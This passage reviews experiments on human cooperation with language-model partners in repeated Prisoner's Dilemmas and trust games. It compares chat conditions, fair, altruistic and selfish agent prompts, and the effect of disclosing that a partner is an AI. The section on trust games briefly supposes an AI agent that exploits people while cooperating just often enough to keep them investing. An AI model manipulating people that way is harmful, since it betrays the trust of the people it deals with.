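Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation helps people cooperate with such a partner. At two British universities, 234 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with the same payoffs as in the earlier comparison of always cooperating and grim trigger. Most played with GPT-5.2 and knew it was a chatbot. Some of them could not talk to it, some chatted with it once before each repeated game, and some chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round. The chatbot started each repeated game with no memory of the previous ones, as a new human partner would.

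| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Participant cooperated, all rounds | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Participant cooperated, first rounds | 58% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| Both players cooperated | 45% | 81% | 83% | 69% |
| Joint score per round, out of 60 | 46–47 | 55–56 | 56 | 52–53 |

The joint scores in the last row are calculated from the published rates. A round is worth 60 points to the pair if both cooperate, 37 if only one does and 34 if neither does. Because the last two values are so close, the joint score depends almost entirely on how often both cooperate. One chat with the AI raised the joint score by about 9 points a round.

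Chatting changed what people did much more than what the AI did. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 89 per cent of games in every condition, and in nearly all games without chat. But without a chat, people could not know this, and more than four in ten opened by defecting. Chatting again before later rounds raised cooperation by less than a percentage point. When people played each other in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, chatting every round raised cooperation by 11 points compared with a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people used the later chats to repair cooperation after a defection, which they seldom needed to do with an AI that rarely defected first.

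Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games without chat, 27 per cent with one chat and 32 per cent with chat every round. The person defected first in nearly all of the breakdowns without chat, 82 per cent of those with one chat and 95 per cent of those with chat every round. The AI then punished the person for an average of 2.4 rounds without chat, but for less than one round with chat every round.

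Tit-for-tat best described the AI's play in every condition, with or without chat, and games lasted about 4.3 rounds on average. Over a game of that length with a tit-for-tat partner, someone who always defects earns about 93 points and someone who always cooperates earns about 129. At 8 pence a point, the defector earns £2.86 less. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of the participants who could not chat played as if they always defected, compared with 6 per cent or fewer in the other groups.

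Participants' actual earnings averaged £14.89, including a £5 fee. The study clearly shows that chat improved the joint outcome, but the person's own gain is less certain because Anwar and Georgalos do not break down earnings by condition.

### What people's strategies were

When people could chat every round, they cooperated with the AI about 8 percentage points more often than with another person. The difference was borderline significant ($p = 0.051$), and in the last three games it was 3 points and not significant. People seem to have needed some experience to trust each other as much as they trusted the AI.

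Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies the participants followed. Their method takes a list of possible strategies and finds the mix that makes the observed choices most likely, allowing for occasional mistakes.

| Participants' estimated strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
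| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |

With chat every round, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation when the partner was the AI and tit-for-tat when it was a person. After only one chat with the AI, the most common strategy with it was grim trigger. The contrast between partners in the condition with chat every round is also weaker than it looks, because all the cooperative strategies in the table lead to the same moves until somebody defects. Only 16 per cent of rounds with the AI in that condition followed a defection, so some people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may have been willing to punish the AI but never had a reason to. The difference between partners was clear for tit-for-tat ($p = 0.001$) but not for unconditional cooperation ($p = 0.062$).

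Anwar and Georgalos write that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats pools messages from people and the AI, but it mostly describes the AI, which made nearly all the threats and often forgave instead of carrying them out. With chat every round, GPT-5.2 threatened punishment in 64 per cent of its 849 sets of messages, while people did so in 1.6 per cent of theirs, or about 14 times. At least 94 of the 108 threats that could be checked against what happened next must therefore have come from the AI.

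In the chat before a game, the AI almost always stated a rule for how it would respond to the other player, most often tit-for-tat. People in the condition without chat therefore had a partner that reciprocated silently, while those in the condition with one chat had a partner that also explained itself. The rise from 49 to 84 per cent suggests that explanation matters a great deal, as it did for S#, the program that reciprocated and sent short messages. But people could also make promises in the chat, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of hearing the rule from the effect of agreeing to it. It also didn't include an AI partner that always cooperated, or measure whether people would choose to play with the AI again.

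The groups differed in other ways too. The people who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who couldn't chat and those who played with another person were in Birmingham. Chats before every round lasted up to 120 seconds with the AI but 40 seconds with a person, because the chatbot replied more slowly. These differences are unlikely to explain a 35-point jump, but they could explain much of an 8-point gap between partners.

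### A fair partner and an altruistic one

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of the AI, whereas Anwar and Georgalos used one, so it gives more direct evidence about what kind of prosocial partner works. The researchers recruited 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. Each played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every round. The partners were other students or agents based on GPT-4. Each player sent two messages before choosing.

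Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10.

The agents' prompts differed only in how they described the agent's character. A "cooperative" agent was to maximise both players' payoffs and care about its partner's feelings. A "selfish" agent was to care only about its own payoff. A "fair" agent was to maximise its own payoff while also valuing fairness and its partner's interests, though less than its own. The researchers did not tell any agent which action to choose. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, calls the cooperative agents altruistic, a better name because fair agents also cooperated most of the time.

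The SVO formula shows how these characters might lead to different play. With these payoffs, as with those in the British experiment, an SVO agent with moderate concern for its partner is a conditional cooperator. Here that means an angle between about 9.5° and 37°. An agent that cares about its partner but puts itself first could easily fall in that range, while one at 45° would cooperate regardless of what its partner did. The language models' reward did not include this formula, but their behaviour fits the pattern. The altruistic agents almost always cooperated, the fair ones usually did, and the selfish ones mostly defected.

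Wang and colleagues told half of the participants whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines". The others knew only that a partner could be either. The next table gives the difference between how often people cooperated with each kind of agent and how often they cooperated with each other, in standard deviations:

| Agent | Identity disclosed | Identity not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
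| Fair | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Altruistic | −0.52 | −0.19 |
| Selfish | −0.97 | −0.46 |

When people knew their partner was artificial, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but clearly less with altruistic agents. Participants rated both kinds of agent as more trustworthy, likeable, cooperative and fair than human partners, and found the altruistic agents' messages clearer and more courteous than the fair agents'. Dislike or suspicion therefore can't explain why they cooperated less with the altruistic agents. As with the gentle Coins agents, people could like a partner and still take advantage of it.

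Conversation didn't prevent this either. Every type of agent often got people to agree to mutual cooperation, and the altruistic agents cooperated as agreed. But people broke promises to altruistic agents more often than to fair ones, and to machines more often than to other people.

### Does breaking promises help?

Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. In Wang and colleagues' data, people cooperated most when the agents they met broke a few promises and least when the agents broke many. The researchers suggest that fair agents did well because they were imperfect in a human way, ready to cooperate but also to withdraw.

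The data don't establish that conclusion. The curve combines all three kinds of agent, with the fair agents between the altruistic ones, which kept their promises, and the selfish ones, which usually broke them. It therefore mostly repeats the finding that fair agents got the most cooperation. The agents' characters also affected what they wrote, and the fair agents persuaded more people to agree to cooperate in the first place. Their language could explain the difference, even if their broken promises had no effect or did some harm. A better test would give two groups of agents the same messages and vary only how often they break their word.

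People's expectations of each other may be a better explanation. After playing, participants guessed how often others in the same condition had cooperated, with a bonus of 10 yuan for a correct answer. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher than those who had played with people. Estimates from people with altruistic partners were split, perhaps because some thought people should return the kindness and others thought everyone would exploit it. These estimates predicted cooperation better than any rating of the partner did, but participants who had already defected may have assumed that others had too.

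Perceived intelligence also predicted cooperation with the agents, but trustworthiness did not. People rated the fair and selfish agents as intelligent as human partners. Agents that broke more promises seemed slightly more intelligent (a correlation of 0.11). This is another weak sign that people may associate restraint with a lack of ability, as they did in Coins.

### Earnings with fair and altruistic agents

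More cooperation from people doesn't necessarily mean better results for them or for the pair. Someone playing with an agent that always cooperates earns 70 points a round by cooperating and 80 by defecting. With a fair agent, even a person who always cooperates sometimes earns 10.

The joint score depends on how often both players cooperate. If the person cooperates with probability $c$ and the agent with probability $a$, and their choices are independent, the expected joint score is

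$$80 + 10(c+a) + 40ca.$$

Suppose people cooperate half the time with a fair agent that cooperates 85 per cent of the time. On average, the person earns 67.5 points and the agent 43, for a total of 110.5. The total would be the same with an altruistic agent if people cooperated only 41 per cent of the time, but the person would earn 75.9 points and the agent 34.6.

These invented rates show why we can't tell from the study's main result which agent is better. Wang and colleagues report an average payment of 63.4 yuan across the whole experiment, but they don't compare what people earned with each type of agent. People probably earned the most with the altruistic agents. Whether pairs with a fair agent earned more in total depends on how much the agent's defections offset people's extra cooperation. If the agent were playing on behalf of another person, an altruistic agent would earn that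 person less when its partner was exploitative, which would be a good reason to prefer a fair one.

The fair character's behavior also depends on the underlying model. Wang and colleagues ran the same prompts with newer models, with agents playing only other agents. Fair agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke promises more often and cooperated less than those based on GPT-4. A prompt that produced a well-accepted partner in 2024 may therefore produce a less cooperative one with another model, though the researchers did not test the newer versions with people.

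### Choosing between a person and an AI

In these experiments, the researchers assigned participants their partners. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, instead let participants choose. In small groups of people and language-model bots, candidates sent messages and a participant selected one to play with. The bots were more prosocial than the human candidates, and their writing was different enough that participants could in principle tell which candidates were bots.

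When the researchers hid which candidates were bots, participants did not choose the bots more often. They tended to credit humans with the bots' generosity, so they couldn't learn which kind of partner treated them well. Labelling the bots made participants less likely to choose them at first, but it also let participants connect good treatment with bots, and over time they came to choose the bots more often than the human candidates.

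People who chose whether to play Coins with an agent again did so after a single game, and the agent had no rivals. In this experiment, a trustworthy machine competed with people and could win, but only after people had learned what to expect from machines. Disclosure harmed the bots at the first choice and helped them in later ones, so a study that recorded only one of these stages would have missed the reversal.

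The preference also depends on how the human candidates behave. If people are less trustworthy than the bots, choosing a bot earns more, so the choice needn't mean that anyone likes machines better. Among very reliable people, the bots might gain much less from being labelled.

Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found a related change over time in a repeated trust game. Participants invested money with a partner who could return some of it or keep it. They trusted human and AI partners about equally at the start, but as the game went on, they invested more with the AI and were more willing to keep investing after a loss.

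To explain this, Tan and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices. In models of this type, a person expects some return $V$, sees the actual return $r$, and changes the expectation to

$$V + \eta(r - V),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly one result counts. Suppose someone expects a return of 0.8 and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the expectation falls to 0.4, but with a rate of 0.2 it falls only to 0.64. Tan and colleagues estimated a lower learning rate after bad results from an AI than after bad results from a person. People may have treated the AI's failure to return money as less of a betrayal, or as a less reliable sign of what it would do next.

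That patience would help both a prosocial agent that occasionally makes mistakes and an agent that exploits people while cooperating just often enough to keep them investing.

### The effect of saying that a partner is an AI

When people treat a real person and a real chatbot differently, the cause could be what they were told about each partner or how each one behaved. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed only what people were told. Thirty people each played 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with what they were told was a person, 50 with a rule-based program and 50 with a language model. All three partners were GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score.

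The description significantly affected most of the behaviour measured, including how often people cooperated, how often they cooperated unprompted and how readily they restored trust. This is direct evidence that beliefs about a partner matter even when the same system makes the choices. The size of the effect over 50 rounds is harder to interpret, because the model could respond to the participant's earlier moves. If someone began more cautiously with a supposed machine, the model might defect more in return, and a small initial difference could grow. The sample was also small, and a partner told to maximise its own score is a poor stand-in for a prosocial one.

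In a larger online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*) found that people became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and coordinated less well, when ChatGPT decided on their partner's behalf. Their choices still affected another person, so they can't have been less cooperative only because they thought nobody would be harmed. Perhaps they felt less obliged to someone who had left the decision to a machine, or expected the machine to choose differently.

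### When the machine penalty appears

The machine penalty varied between experiments. It appeared when Americans made a single choice in the Trust game after a program had cooperated, and when people in China interacted with altruistic agents. It did not appear with the fair agents in the same Chinese study, or when British participants chatted with GPT-5.2. Conversation, reciprocity and disclosure could each explain part of this variation.

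Conversation clearly raises cooperation with machines. Anwar and Georgalos also cite an experiment by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) in which communication raised cooperation with language models in games played only once. But it raises cooperation between people too. To show that it removes the machine penalty, researchers need to measure cooperation with people ($H$) and with machines ($M$), both with and without chat, and compare the two gaps:

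$$(H_{\text{no chat}} - M_{\text{no chat}}) - (H_{\text{chat}} - M_{\text{chat}}).$$

A positive result would mean that chat had narrowed the gap. Anwar and Georgalos had no pairs of people without chat, so they measured only the gap with chat. They suggest that there was a penalty without chat but not with it, citing how often people defected on an AI that had opened by cooperating. Yet without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent between people in the earlier experiment with the same payoffs. If anything, this is evidence against a penalty, although random errors made cooperation riskier in the earlier experiment. Wang and colleagues' participants also played a version of their game without messages as part of a larger study, which could supply the missing comparison.

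In the Chinese study, chat alone was not enough to make people cooperate with AI agents as much as they did with each other. They cooperated less with the altruistic agents, even though these could talk as freely as the fair ones.

Reciprocity accounts well for the British result, because people met the same AI for several rounds, it announced that it would respond to defection, and a person who ignored this usually lost money. Reciprocity can't explain the success of the fair agents in the same way, since participants never met the same partner twice and no agent could punish a person who had exploited it. If reciprocity helped there, it must have worked through people's sense of what was fair or normal. Someone might feel obliged to cooperate with a partner that defends its own interests, but not with one that seems content to lose. Wang and colleagues' results fit this idea, but the researchers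 didn't test it separately from the agents' messages.

Disclosing that a partner is an AI can also reduce cooperation, but it doesn't always do so. When Wang and colleagues withheld the partners' identity, the gap for altruistic agents fell from 0.52 to 0.19 standard deviations. Part of that drop may have come from the human pairs, who also knew that their partner might be a machine and could have cooperated less with each other as a result. When the researchers did disclose the agents' identity, the fair agents still got about as much cooperation as people did.

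The studies suggest that the label matters most when people know little else about a partner, or when they can exploit it without consequences. Experience with a trustworthy machine can outweigh the label, as can a clear agreement with a machine that will respond if the person breaks it. The evidence for chat and for fairness comes mainly from students playing Prisoner's Dilemmas, so these findings are less certain to hold in a game like Coins, where a person has to work out from an agent's movements whether it is cooperating.
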